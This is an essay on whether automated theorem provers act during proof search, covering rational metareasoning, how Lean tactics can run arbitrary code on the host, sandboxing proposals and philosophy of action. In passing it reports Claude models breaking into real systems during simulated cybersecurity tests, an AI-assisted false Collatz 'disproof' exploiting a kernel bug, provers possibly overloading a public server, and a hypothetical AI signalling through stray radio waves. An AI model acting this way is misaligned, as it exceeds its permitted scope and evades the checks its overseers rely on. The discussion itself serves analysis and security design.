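Some researchers also describe thinking as a series of actions. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea, known as rational metareasoning, in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A system with limited time has to decide which computations to carry out before it acts. *Selecting Computations* (2012), which builds on their work, calls this a metalevel decision and the choice of what to do in the real world an object-level decision. When Russell and Wefald applied the idea to a program that played the board game Othello, the program's moves were object-level actions, and exploring a line of play before moving was a metalevel action.

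Like other actions, computations use resources and have benefits. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) contrasts external actions, such as opening a door, with internal ones, such as writing data to memory, and points out that both may use the same time and energy. A computation is worth the time and energy it uses if it is likely enough to lead to a better choice.

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of a computation c as a formula, which we can rearrange as

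VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ E(U(a) | b′) ] − maxₐ E(U(a) | b) − cost(c)

Here b stands for the system's current beliefs, b′ for its beliefs after the computation, and U(a) for the utility of action a, which measures how good its outcome is. The first term is the expected utility of the best action after the computation, averaged over the computation's possible results. The second term is the expected utility of the best action available now. The difference is what the system can expect to gain by computing before it acts.

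Suppose there are two routes to a goal. Route A succeeds with probability 0.5 and route B, independently, with probability 0.4. There is time to take only one of them, and success is worth 1. Without further information, the best choice is A, with an expected utility of 0.5. Now suppose that a test costing 0.02 would reveal whether B works. There is a probability of 0.4 that it does, in which case we take B and are sure to succeed. Otherwise, with probability 0.6, we take A and succeed half the time. The value of the test is

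0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.18

The test raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7, which is the probability that at least one of the routes works.

A test that could never change the decision would be a waste. If a weaker test could only raise B's chances to 0.48 or lower them to 0.32, we would take A either way, so its value would be −0.02. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a summary of Russell and Wefald's book, lists this as one of two situations in which computing is pointless. The other is when the time a computation takes outweighs its benefit. Once no remaining computation has a positive value, the system should stop computing and act.

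Later researchers turned this theory into a Markov decision process about thinking. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the states are beliefs and the actions are computations, plus a special action, ⊥, that ends deliberation and carries out the best available choice. In its running example, an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. Each simulation of the storm improves the manager's estimate of the damage to one city, but there isn't time to run them all. Computations "have no external effects", so the reward for each one is minus its cost, and only ⊥ brings a reward from the outside world.

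We can describe a prover in the same way, with trying tactics as computation and returning the proof as ⊥. This puts the answers-only view in mathematical form but gives us no new reason to believe it, because the model defines computations as having no external effects. If a wiring fault made one of the manager's storm simulations set off the evacuation sirens, people would hear them, but the model could not represent that effect. Modeling a prover's search as pure computation likewise assumes that the search changes nothing outside the prover.

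The two formal descriptions classify the same event differently. Running a tactic in Lean is an action in the standard account of proving, but in the metareasoning account it is a computation that comes before the real action. Proving is awkward to fit into the metareasoning account because testing a tactic and applying it are the same event, whereas in the example of the two routes, testing route B and taking it were separate events. The most reliable way to find out whether a tactic closes a goal is to run it, and if it does, that part of the proof is finished.

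### Simulating a step and executing it

The relevant distinction is between simulating a step and executing it. Simulating a step means working out what it would lead to without carrying it out, while executing it means carrying it out on the thing it is meant to change.

A chess engine simulates moves before making one. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it evaluated 200 million positions per second, as Callaway and colleagues note, but no piece on the board moved until it had chosen. Considering a terrible move during the search only used a little time. Sezener and Dayan make this point about tree search in general. Choices inside a simulation lose no real reward, so a planner can explore bad moves if it learns something from them. A popular method for choosing which moves to explore instead tries to limit the system's regret, meaning the reward it loses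 through poor choices.

A prover such as AlphaProof executes steps as it searches. Lean runs each tactic, and the tactic changes the actual proof state. Unlike a move chosen by search in a board game, the step does not have to be carried out later on a real board. A failed tactic may still waste only a little time, but the nature of the search no longer guarantees this. It depends on whether the tactic changed anything important besides the proof state.

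A chess engine, like a prover, runs real code and changes real memory, and in that sense every computation is physical. The two differ in what the search chooses. A chess engine chooses a move, which is a piece of data, and the engine's own fixed code works out the new position. A bad move can produce a losing position on an imaginary board, but it cannot give the computer a new program to run. A prover chooses a tactic, which is itself code, and what that code might do besides proving things depends on Lean and the host.

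This difference comes from how people build provers today, not from mathematics. A developer could train a network to predict the goals that Lean would return and let the prover search using those predictions. The states, actions and intended transitions would be the same, but trying a tactic would be a simulation. A model that writes a whole proof already does something like this when it keeps track of the goals without Lean's help. Lean would still have to execute the finished script at least once. The five items of a Markov decision process don't specify whether the prover runs tactics in Lean or predicts their results.

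The term "simulation" can also be misleading. Tree search researchers usually use it for each pass through the tree, and Wang and colleagues give Reap's budget as 8,192 simulations. But whenever a pass expands a state, Lean executes the new tactics.

An experiment in electronics shows what difference execution can make. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular repeating signal. The algorithm proposed ways of connecting transistors, kept and varied the designs that scored well, and discarded the others. The experimenters built each design on a circuit board with programmable switches and measured its output, instead of testing it in software. One circuit scored well without being an oscillator. It was a simple radio that used the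 tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers, which it then amplified.

An ordinary software simulation of the transistors would not have included the computers in the room, so this circuit would have scored badly. The evolutionary algorithm would have been the same in either case, since it only received a score for each design. Running the candidates in hardware gave the search access to things the experimenters had not included in their description of the problem. The search could use them without any knowledge of radio or any goal of reaching the other computers.

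The radio circuit survived because the stray signal improved its score. A tactic that wrote a file would normally gain nothing from it, since whether Lean accepts a proof depends on the proof itself. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect provers to find such tricks often. It does show that a search extends to whatever its candidates can physically affect or detect while they run, which may be more than its designers had in mind.

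Telling a system that its surroundings are simulated doesn't change what its commands can affect. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed several cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models, told that they were in a simulation, broke into real systems because a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Without that connection, the same commands would have affected only the test machines, whatever anyone had told the models. For a prover, the relevant connections are those of the computer on which Lean runs the tactics.

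## Code that runs when Lean tries a proof

Tactics are Lean programs, so what they can do to a computer depends on what Lean programs can do. Most functions in a Lean library are pure, meaning they always return the same output for the same input and change nothing else. Addition is pure, and so is a sorting function that returns a new list without changing the original. A side effect is a change a program makes beyond returning its result, such as writing a file or opening a network connection. Programmers often use the term more loosely, and the definition in Lean's *Summary* of its programming model also covers reading a file and "triggering industrial machinery".

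### How Lean keeps track of side effects

A proof assistant has a special reason to keep pure functions apart from programs with side effects. Suppose Lean treated `roll`, a function that returns a random number from 1 to 6, as an ordinary number. In logic, every statement of the form x = x is true, so `roll = roll` would have to be true. But if Lean computed the two sides separately, it might get 2 = 5, and a false equation can be used to prove anything.

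The Lean Language Reference's *IO* chapter adds a practical reason for not letting Lean write files while it compares two expressions. Lean uses rules of thumb to order the computations in a comparison, and its developers may change those rules. It also sometimes computes with variables that have no values yet. If these computations could write files, nobody could predict which files Lean would write, or in what order.

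Lean therefore gives programs that may have side effects a type of their own. An expression of type `Nat` is a natural number. An expression of type `IO Nat` describes a process that would return a natural number if Lean ran it, and that might change other things or end in an error. The Lean Language Reference's *Logical Model* page explains this type as a function on the entire world, which we can write as

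IO α : World → World × (α or an error)

The program takes the state of the world and returns a result and a new state. No computer can store the world, so Lean uses a token to stand for it. Each basic operation takes the token and returns another, which keeps the operations in the right order.

Lean's documentation calls expressions of this type "IO actions", although an IO action does nothing until Lean's runtime system, the part that runs programs, executes it. For example, `IO.FS.removeFile "notes.txt"` describes the deletion of a file. A programmer can name this expression, pass it to a function or prove a theorem about it, and the file stays where it is. The kernel evaluates expressions but never executes IO actions, so it could check a theorem about `removeFile` without deleting anything.

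Lean code cannot turn an `IO Nat` into a plain `Nat` except with a few clearly marked unsafe operators. In most of Lean, a programmer can therefore tell from a function's type whether it might affect anything outside the program.

### What tactics can do

That test doesn't work for tactics. A tactic has to do more than return a value: it changes the list of goals, reports errors and looks up theorems. Lean provides these abilities in layers, and each layer in this table can also do everything that the layers above it can:

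| Layer | What it adds |
|---|---|
| `EIO` | Side effects, and errors of a chosen type |
| `CoreM` | The definitions and theorems available so far, settings and messages |
| `MetaM` | Placeholders for the missing parts of an unfinished proof |
| `TermElabM` | Tools for turning what the user typed into complete expressions |
| `TacticM` | The list of open goals |

`EIO` is a version of IO that lets the programmer choose the type of error. Topaz (2023) asked for a diagram of these layers in *Map of Lean's monads*, and the mathematician Patrick Massot drew one. Mario Carneiro, a longtime contributor to Lean, later pointed out that the diagram lacked a link between `CoreM` and IO. Lean's documentation for `CoreM` includes the function that provides this link and so lets any tactic use ordinary IO.

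The `assumption` tactic and a tactic that deletes every file it can find have the same type, `TacticM Unit`. The type shows only that a tactic could have side effects, which is true of every tactic. Lean's developers write in their guide to validating proofs that tactics and other metaprograms "can perform arbitrary actions when run". They add that just building a library from a determined attacker can compromise a computer so badly that no later check run on it can be trusted.

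Some tactics need these powers. One of Lean's standard tactics, `bv_decide`, proves statements about fixed-length binary numbers, such as the 64-bit integers in a processor. According to Lean's documentation, it negates the statement, translates the result into a circuit and then into a logical formula, and passes the formula to a SAT solver called CaDiCaL. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, the tactic fails. Otherwise the solver produces a certificate that no such values exist, and Lean checks it. Lean runs CaDiCaL as a separate process, so an ordinary call to `bv_decide` starts another program on the host.

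### A proof that writes to a log file

We can separate a tactic's side effects from its contribution to a proof by proving the same equation twice. As Topaz (2024), in *run_term*, explained, `run_tac` lets the author of a proof run `TacticM` code in the middle of it:

```
import Lean

theorem quiet : 2 + 2 = 4 := by
  rfl

theorem logged : 2 + 2 = 4 := by
  run_tac do
    let log ← IO.FS.Handle.mk "proofs.log" .append
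    log.putStrLn "tried rfl"
  rfl
```

The proof of `quiet` has one tactic, `rfl`, which proves an equation when both sides compute to the same thing. In `logged`, Lean first opens a file called `proofs.log`, creating it if necessary, and adds a line to the end. It then runs `rfl`. The logging code doesn't touch the goal, so both scripts produce the same proof term:

```
Eq.refl (2 + 2)
```

For any x, `Eq.refl x` is a proof that x = x. The kernel accepts this one as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 because 2 + 2 and 4 compute to the same number. Neither term refers to the log file, so someone who received only the terms could not tell which script, if either, had written to the disk. The terms would still be identical if `logged` had sent an email or kept a processor busy for a week.

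Lean adds a line to the log file each time it runs the proof of `logged`, including when someone edits the proof in a code editor and Lean reruns it. But once Lean has compiled the file containing the theorem, other files can import it and use `logged` in any number of proofs without running its tactics again, so the log stays the same.

### Candidates that nobody sees

If we change the statement of `logged` to 2 + 2 = 5, `rfl` fails and Lean rejects the proof. Lean still adds a line to the log, because it writes that line before it runs `rfl`.

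How much of a rejected script runs depends on what is wrong with it. A script with a syntax error near the beginning may not run at all. If the fifth tactic fails, the first four have already run. If the kernel rejects the finished proof term, every tactic that produced it has run. A prover may also discard a valid proof because it has found a shorter one.

Lean can undo part of a failed attempt. When one approach fails and a tactic tries another, Lean restores what its documentation for `CoreM` calls the "backtrackable parts of the state", such as the definitions available so far. As with Reap's saved proof states, other changes to the computer remain, and Lean cannot take back a message that a tactic has sent over the network.

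Suppose, for illustration, that a prover tries 4,096 scripts for a theorem and returns one of them, and that one script in a thousand has a stray side effect, such as leaving a temporary file behind. The expected number of stray effects is then 4,096 × 0.001 ≈ 4. If the scripts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶, about 98%. But if stray effects have no bearing on whether a proof succeeds, the chance that the returned script contains one is only 1 in 1,000. An output limit restricts the contents of the returned script, or reduces it to a single bit, but does not limit the 4,096 executions.

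Scripts from the same model are not really independent. A model might repeat a pattern in hundreds of scripts for one theorem, then never use it for the next. The average would still be about four per theorem, but a long stretch without stray effects would be weaker evidence about what happens next.

Large provers run far more candidates than this. *Running Lean at Scale* describes how Harmonic, the company behind the prover Aristotle, runs Lean on rented machines. At times during an International Mathematical Olympiad, nearly 500,000 processors were running Lean code at once. If each ran one tactic per second, again only an illustration, an effect with a one-in-a-billion chance per tactic would occur about every 33 minutes.

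Harmonic saves money by using machines that the cloud provider can take back at any moment. If a machine disappears while running a tactic, the system sends the same request to another one. This is harmless to the proof because each request contains both the proof state and the tactic. But if the tactic had added a line to a shared log before the first machine disappeared, the second run would add it again. The scheme works well because most tactics change only the proof state.

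A tactic called `polyrith` shows how ordinary proof attempts can affect someone else's computer. It proved equations between polynomials by finding a suitable combination of known equations. For example, we can prove x = 2 from x + y = 3 and x − y = 1 by adding the two equations and halving the result. To find such combinations, `polyrith` used the program `curl` to send the problem to SageCell, a free web service for mathematical software. It then suggested replacing the call to `polyrith` with a step that stated the combination, so the finished proof needed no internet connection and kept no record of the request.

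Mathlib no longer supports `polyrith` because the server it relied on has shut down. In *Is there a substitute for polyrith yet?* (Irving, 2025), Kevin Buzzard wrote that the server had become overwhelmed, "possibly with AI models spamming polyrith calls". In the discussion *WebSocket service* (Sylvestre, 2026), Andrey Novoseltsev, who maintains SageCell, explained, without mentioning Lean or AI, that some people write scripts that send as many requests as they can and unintentionally make the service unavailable for everyone. A fair limit is hard to set because nobody knows in advance how much computing a request will need.

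If Buzzard's guess is right, provers helped make a public service unavailable to other people just by trying to prove things. None of the tactics would have been malicious, and every finished proof could have been sound. Failed calls would have loaded the server as well as successful ones.

### The argument from code execution

These facts give us an argument that doesn't depend on researchers calling tactics "actions":

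1. To try a candidate in Lean, a prover has Lean run the programs in it.
2. Those programs can change the host.
3. To change the host is to act.
4. So proof search acts.

Premise 1 is true of most Lean provers, with small exceptions. A prover might skip a script it recognizes as ungrammatical, or look up the result of a tactic it has already tried. It might also use a neural network to predict what a tactic would do.

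Premise 1 also covers two different situations. When a prover picks `assumption`, it chooses when to run a program that Lean's developers wrote. With `run_tac`, it can write a new program and have Lean run it immediately. A prover limited to a fixed list of tactics can affect the host only in the ways those tactics allow. If `bv_decide` is on the list, the prover could start a SAT solver, but it could not decide to delete a file. A language model that writes Lean freely has no such restriction.

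Premise 2 claims that the programs "can" change the host. For that to happen, Lean has to offer the operation, the prover has to write a script that uses it, and the operating system has to permit it. If a script tries to write to a protected folder, the operating system blocks it and Lean reports a `permissionDenied` error. Premise 2 is plainly true on an ordinary laptop, where Lean has the same permissions as the person using it. On a carefully restricted machine, it may be true only of unimportant changes.

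Even on the laptop, it doesn't follow that proof search acts. If the programs can change the host, and changing the host is acting, then proof search can act. To conclude that it does act, we need the stronger premise that at least one program actually changes the host.

We could easily make that stronger premise true by counting the memory that every program uses and the heat it gives off. But then a pocket calculator also changes its host, and it becomes much less plausible that changing the host is enough for acting. If we ignore such changes, whether a search made any others depends on what that search did. A run that tried only `rfl`, `simp` and `assumption` might have made none, even if the prover could have written to every file on the laptop.

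The argument still weakens the answers-only view, because trying a proof in Lean involves running programs with access to files and processes. People often assume that nothing outside the prover changes during the search, since trying a proof sounds like checking a sum, but a defender of the view needs evidence of this for the particular host and run. A defender could also argue that some changes to the host are not actions, such as those nobody intended.

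### Other proof assistants

Proof checking doesn't have to involve running programs from the proof's author. Metamath, a proof assistant that the American engineer Norman Megill began in the early 1990s, works without them. A Metamath proof is a list of labels, each of which names a hypothesis, an axiom or an earlier theorem. The checker reads the labels in order and keeps a stack of statements:

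1. If the label names a hypothesis, the checker puts that hypothesis on the stack.
2. If the label names an axiom or theorem, the checker removes as many statements as that result requires. It checks that they match the result's hypotheses when we substitute suitable expressions for its variables. It then puts the conclusion, with the same substitutions, on the stack.
3. At the end, the checker accepts the proof if the only statement left is the one to be proved.

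None of the labels in a Metamath proof is a program, so unless the checker has a bug, the worst that a bad candidate can do is waste the checker's time and memory. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-f, an early prover based on a language model, searched for Metamath proofs and found some that the community added to its main library. So proof search does not require the kind of code execution that Lean allows.

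Metamath's checker does not fill in missing steps, so anyone who wants automation has to write a separate program that produces the labels. That program can have side effects like any other, but someone who only checks the proof doesn't have to run it. Lean's exported proof terms can also be checked without running the tactics that produced them, but the terms can be enormous, and Lean users rely on tactics partly to avoid writing such terms themselves.

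Other proof assistants come closer to Lean. Paulino, Testa and colleagues, in *Metaprogramming in Lean 4*, compare the languages in which people write metaprograms for them. Isabelle uses ML and Scala, Rocq (formerly Coq) uses OCaml, and Agda uses Haskell, while Lean mostly uses Lean itself. What matters for side effects is how easily a proof script can bring in such a program:

| System | What a proof script contains | Programs the script can bring with it |
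|---|---|---|
| Metamath | Labels | None |
| HOL Light | OCaml code | Any OCaml program |
| Isabelle | Proof text, with optional blocks of ML | Any ML program |
| Rocq | Mostly tactics in a restricted language | OCaml plugins, which someone must build and load separately |
| Lean | Tactics, including new ones in the same file | Any Lean program |

Rocq's usual tactic language, Ltac, has commands for changing goals but none for opening files. That makes stray effects less likely but doesn't rule them out. For example, `lia`, a standard tactic for integer arithmetic, can save its results in a cache file on disk. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool starts outside provers to find a proof, much as `bv_decide` starts a SAT solver.

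HOL Light and Isabelle follow a 1970s design called LCF, for which the computer scientist Robin Milner created the language ML. Paulson (2026) explains in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that theorems in this design belong to an abstract type, and a program can create a value of that type only by using the rules of inference. A tactic can be any ML program, but it can produce a theorem only through valid steps. The system doesn't need to store a proof term, which saves a great deal of memory.

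A proof system can be very good at rejecting false theorems but still offer no protection against side effects, such as changes to files. Paulson, who created Isabelle, recommends HOL Light or its relative HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, meaning that the system accepts no false theorems. Yet a HOL Light proof script is an OCaml program that can do almost anything to the computer it runs on.

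Paulson compares stored proof terms to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown. His objection concerns soundness and memory. His comparison leaves out that a stored term also helps avoid side effects, because a second person can check the theorem without running the author's code. In a system that stores no terms, the usual way to recheck a theorem is to rerun the script.

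### Proposals to restrict Lean

Lean's users have known about this risk for years. Buzzard (2022) asked in *algorithm for avoiding having my hard drive wiped* how to mark 20 student projects safely. He was using Lean 3, the previous version, and planned to search each project for `run_cmd`, a command that runs code, before opening it. Others suggested more words to look for. Carneiro replied that running Lean code was "completely unsafe" without protection from outside Lean. He then posted a short script that started a harmless system program without containing any of the obvious words.

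Someone in the same discussion mentioned a different approach, Agda's `--safe` option, which forbids new axioms, running arbitrary code, and making requests to the operating system. Agda's users can therefore choose a restricted version of the language when they check someone else's work.

In June 2025 a Lean user similarly proposed, in *lockdown mode* (2025), that Lean block access to files, other processes and the internet by default. The user argued that proving theorems was Lean's main use anyway, and that mathematicians should be able to install new libraries without risking a virus or the theft of their data. Henrik Böving, a Lean developer, replied that people could already run Lean in a sandbox. Jovan Gerbscheid, another user, thought most people wouldn't bother, although they might well run code they had no reason to trust.

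Böving also explained why Lean could not enforce such a rule by itself. A tactic can call C code, which Lean's types do not control, and that code can ask the operating system to open a network connection. The restriction therefore has to come from the operating system. The proposer accepted this and found suitable mechanisms for Linux and Windows. Markus Himmel, who also works on Lean, then objected that the developers already had trouble maintaining Lean on four main platforms, and each would need its own version of the restriction. The proposer decided to look for an approach that would need less maintenance.

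A few weeks later, Aniva (2025), in *Unsafe prohibition flag in `Elab.Term.Context`*, proposed a narrower idea, an optional setting that would stop a proof script from running its own arbitrary code but still let it use existing tactics. In the log-file example, Lean would refuse `run_tac` but accept `rfl`. Aniva wanted to place trust in the people who write tactics, "rather than whatever thing wrote a proof".

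This suits provers well, since few people write the standard tactics and a model may write millions of scripts. But the setting would apply only inside proofs, so a candidate that defined a new command before the theorem could still run code. Eric Wieser, a Mathlib contributor, asked what would happen to tactics that safely evaluate something simple, such as an expression for a natural number. Aniva would have let each tactic's author decide whether to obey the setting, so the protection would depend on many separate judgments.

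The debate returned in the summer of 2026, after an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture exploited a kernel bug that only metaprograms could reach. Some people suggested removing or restricting metaprogramming, which de Moura (2026) called misguided in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean's design assumes that elaboration may go wrong, so the kernel has to reject a bad proof term whatever produced it. An attacker could also bypass elaboration by writing a compiled Lean file directly or altering the computer's memory. Removing metaprogramming would block one route to the bug without fixing it.

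This is a convincing argument about soundness, but it doesn't settle whether Lean should restrict side effects, because the kernel cannot prevent a file deletion that happens before it receives the proof term. A candidate that could not run new code would have fewer ways to damage the host, even if it were just as likely to prove a false theorem. The objections to this restriction are the practical ones from 2025, that C code can get around rules inside Lean and that rules in the operating system take work to maintain. Removing metaprogramming would also remove tactics, since every tactic is a metaprogram.

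### When running the code is part of the proof

In all these examples, we could discard the record of what ran and keep the proof. Native evaluation is an exception. A long calculation can settle some statements, such as the claim that every even number from 4 to 1,000,000 is the sum of two primes. A program can test each number and return true or false. Lean's `decide` tactic can turn such a program into a proof if someone has shown that the program's answer settles the statement. Normally the kernel does the calculation itself by unfolding definitions, which can be very slow.

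With the option `+native`, Lean instead compiles the program into machine code and runs it. If the calculation returns true, Lean adds an axiom stating this, and the proof uses the axiom. The kernel then checks everything except the calculation. The `bv_decide` tactic also relies on native evaluation.

A theorem proved by native evaluation depends on the compiler and on any shortcuts in the library. A library author can have Lean replace a slow function with a faster one when compiling a program, but the kernel still uses the original definition. If the two functions give different results for even one input, someone could use the difference to prove a false statement. Lean's developers regard `bv_decide` as generally trustworthy because it uses native evaluation in a fixed way that people have reviewed. They are more cautious about letting any proof use native evaluation freely.

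Up to version 4.28, Lean recorded all native evaluation steps under a single axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29, `decide +native` and `bv_decide` have added a separate axiom for each calculation. A reader can list a theorem's axioms and see that it relies on native evaluation, but outside checkers cannot repeat the calculation because they don't have Lean's compiler.

The run that supports such a theorem need not have side effects. Testing even numbers is a pure calculation that can leave every file on the host unchanged. Writing the line in `proofs.log` changed the host but contributed nothing to the proof. So we cannot tell from a program's importance to a proof whether it changed anything outside the prover.

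Native evaluation also complicates the answers-only argument, which relies on a checker that can verify a finished proof without any record of how anyone found it. With native evaluation, the finished proof contains only an axiom about what a program returned. A skeptical reader has to run the program again or find another proof to check that axiom.

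## Whether reasoning is itself a kind of doing

The broadest argument that provers act does not mention log files or network requests. It needs only some physics:

1. Every proof search is a computation on a physical machine.
2. Every such computation changes the machine's surroundings, because the machine draws power and gives off heat and radio waves.
3. Anything that changes its surroundings acts.
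4. So every proof search acts.

Premises 1 and 2 are true and would remain true with better engineering. All practical computers erase information as they work, and erasing each bit at room temperature must give off at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat.

Premise 3 is too broad. By its standard, a pocket calculator acts when it warms the air, and so do a kettle and a person in a deep sleep. If acting requires no more than this, we learn nothing about provers by saying that they act.

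The size of a change doesn't determine whether it is an action, though it does affect how much the change matters. A data center gives off far more heat than a calculator, but so does a steelworks, and a person can act by moving one finger a few millimeters to send an email.

A more promising addition is a link between the change and the choice that produced it. In an ordinary search, heat plays no part in the choice of tactics, and the prover would pick the same ones if the machine gave off no heat. In the Arbital dialogue, Bob worried about an AI that sent signals through stray radio waves from its circuits. Those waves would be a by-product of computation, as heat is, but that AI would choose its computations to produce them. Philosophers have long tried to define this kind of link, mostly with people in mind.

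### Intentional under some description

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains if we subtract an arm's going up from someone's raising it. If a tickle makes a sleeper's arm go up, the arm moves but the sleeper has not raised it. Perhaps the most widely accepted answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, is the causal theory pioneered by Donald Davidson, on which a desire and a belief explain an action by causing it. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He may also want a cream soda and think that Gus sells it. That would be a good reason to go, but it isn't the reason he went if it didn't help cause him to go.

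Suppose someone flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar they don't know is there. They flip the switch and turn on the light intentionally, but alert the burglar unintentionally. Davidson held that these are three descriptions of one action. An event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description, and its consequences, intended or not, then provide more ways to describe it. Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because we can stretch the description of an action to include its results or squeeze it back to the movement of a finger.

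The argument from heat fails because the accordion effect, which lets us redescribe an action to include its results, applies only to something that is already an action. A lecturer who warms the room by talking does perform the act of warming it, because the same event is intentional under the description "giving a lecture". A sleeper may warm the room just as much, but nothing the sleeper's body is doing is intentional under any description. Giving off heat therefore can't make a computation an action.

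The obvious description to try for a prover is "looking for a proof". For this to apply in Davidson's sense, something in the prover must work like a desire for a proof and a belief that a certain tactic will help. Reap has a goal to close and an estimate of how many steps remain, and together they cause the search to follow one tactic rather than another. Davidson's definition does not settle whether that is enough. It could be enough if a belief is whatever plays this causal role, but if beliefs must also connect with many other beliefs, or with experience, then Reap has only a number and a rule for using it.

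Davidson himself illustrated a well-known difficulty for the causal theory. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they gave him reason to make, yet he did not let go intentionally. To exclude such cases, Harry Frankfurt required that the agent guide the movement while it happens. Other philosophers ask whether the movement would have adapted to new information, such as that the rope was stickier than the climber thought. Tree search does well by these standards, since it responds to the result of every tactic until it finds a proof or stops without one.

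Rival theories explain action without relying on desires and beliefs as causes:

- On agent-causal theories, the agent causes things to happen, and we cannot reduce this to causation by the agent's mental states.
- On teleological theories, we explain an action by its goal. If Mary would have eaten her asparagus even if it hadn't been delicious, but not if it had been unhealthy, she ate it for her health.
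- On theories that follow Elizabeth Anscombe, intentional action involves a special, practical kind of knowledge of what one is doing.

The teleological account is the easiest to apply to provers, because we can rerun a search under different conditions and see what changes. Agent causation is the hardest, since we would first have to establish that a prover is an agent.

Davidson's version has a more immediate problem with provers because it defines actions as bodily movements, and a prover has no body to move. He concluded that people never do more than move their bodies, and that "the rest is up to nature". But on a strict reading, adding 67 and 78 in your head would not be an action either, and Peacocke, in *Mental Action*, lists it first among the things people can do intentionally with their minds. If mental arithmetic is an action, the lack of bodily movement doesn't prevent a proof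 search from being one.

### Strawson's dart

In *Mental ballistics* (2003), Galen Strawson argued that very little of our thinking is action. A person can set their mind to a problem, silently repeat the key words, and bring wandering thoughts back to the subject. Strawson accepted these preparations as actions, but thought the ideas and judgments that follow simply happen. He compared imagining something to throwing a dart. The throw is an action, but the dart's entering the board is not another one. After the preparations, the thinker is just "waiting for content to come to mind" (quoted in Seli, 2017, *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*).

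Strawson's main argument is that you cannot intentionally produce a particular thought. To intend to think it, you would need to have its content in mind already, so the thought would already have come to you without your intending it. For example, someone investigating a murder cannot set out to judge that the butler did it, because anyone in a position to form that intention has already made that judgment. Strawson also appeals to experience, reporting that his thoughts feel like things that happen to him.

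Applied to provers, Strawson's view would support the answers-only view. The operator chooses the theorem and starts the run, as a thrower launches a dart. The network then produces tactics much as thoughts occur to a person, so the only action would be the operator's. But the comparison also counts partly against the answers-only view, because Strawson counted bringing the mind back to a problem as an action, and a tree search does something similar when it leaves a failing branch and returns to an earlier one.

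Wu replies in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity* that Strawson's reasoning would rule out bodily action as well. When you reach for a glass, your body automatically sets the acceleration of your hand, the angle of each joint and the order in which your muscles contract, without your choosing them. If nothing automatic can be your own doing, then no part of the reach is your own doing. Strawson cannot count the preparations as actions either, because silently repeating key words uses imagination, which he has already classed as automatic.

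Wu's account treats action as the solution to a selection problem. A mathematics student in an exam has a huge number of propositions in memory and needs a certain axiom of set theory. The axiom may pop into her head, but recalling it is still an action, because what she intends to do helps to select it from everything she might have remembered. A prover that has to find one useful lemma among thousands in Mathlib faces a very similar problem. This similarity doesn't establish that the prover has anything like the student's intention. A search engine also selects a few items from millions, but few people would say that it recalls them.

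Jenkins (2021), in *Reasoning and its limits*, examines the conditions that reasoning supposedly fails to meet, and argues that ordinary actions fail them too:

- Each part of an action must come from an intention to do that part. But a pianist can play a fast, familiar phrase without forming an intention to play the A in the middle of it.
- We must control our actions at every moment. But if controlling an action takes another action, we need a third to control the second, and so on forever. If it takes no action, the control is a mystery.
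- We must be able to do otherwise just before each part. But a sprinter in mid-stride can't stop running at once.

Jenkins compares making an inference to arriving at a shop. You can't arrive without traveling there, and once you have taken the last step you can't avoid arriving. But walking to the shop is still something you do, and arriving is part of it. On this view, we have to assess a piece of reasoning as a whole. A proof search would not be passive just because it chose a single tactic automatically, nor could we show that the search is an action by examining its tactics one at a time.

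Seli argues that Strawson requires an unreasonably direct kind of control, which people lack even over the mental events that Strawson accepts as actions. Seli also questions the evidence from experience, citing an experiment by the psychologists Wegner and Wheatley. Two people jointly moved a computer cursor, and one of them, who was working with the experimenters, sometimes forced it to stop on a particular object. The other person hadn't caused these stops, but rated them as more intended after just hearing the object's name. If beliefs can change how much control people feel, Strawson's theory may be part of why his thoughts feel passive to him. We should be even more careful with a language model that writes "I decided to try induction", since it learned to write such sentences from people.

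### Calculating on paper and reasoning out loud

Levy (2019), in *What Is ‘Mental Action’?*, doubts that we can separate mental acts from bodily ones. This challenges the view that reasoning is a purely mental action that doesn't affect the world. We can't define bodily acts as those that involve movements in the body, because thinking involves movements in the brain. Nor can we define them by the use of muscles, since focusing on a distant rooftop uses muscles in the eyes. These objections assume that mental events are physical, as most philosophers of mind believe.

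Levy adds that the distinction would explain little even if we could draw it. Someone can multiply 233 by 57 in their head or on paper. Either way, the digits come to mind without a prior intention to think of them, and the person can stop at any time. So if multiplying on paper is an action, multiplying in the head is too. This is another reply to Strawson.

On this view, if a prover is acting either when it runs the `constructor` tactic in Lean or when it predicts the tactic's result in its hidden reasoning, it is acting in both cases, even though running the tactic can change the host in ways that predicting its result cannot.

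Jenkins, in *Reasoning’s relation to bodily action*, argues that a bodily act can itself be a step of reasoning. Someone working on a problem out loud says "p" and then "q". They may have no wish to inform anyone, and are talking in order to work out the answer. The usual view, that the words express judgments the person has already made silently, leaves unclear why they would say them. Jenkins concludes that saying "q" can be the act of inferring q, just as a conspirator's wink can be the signal itself rather than the cause of a signal.

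People can infer q without saying anything, but Jenkins replies that this shows only that inferring and saying are different types of event. A particular inference could still be the same event as saying something, just as a particular wink may be a signal even though people often wink without signaling. This reply assumes that when someone does one thing by doing another, only one event takes place. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim rejected this assumption. He denied that Brutus's stabbing of Caesar was the same event as his killing of Caesar, because Brutus could have stabbed him without killing him.

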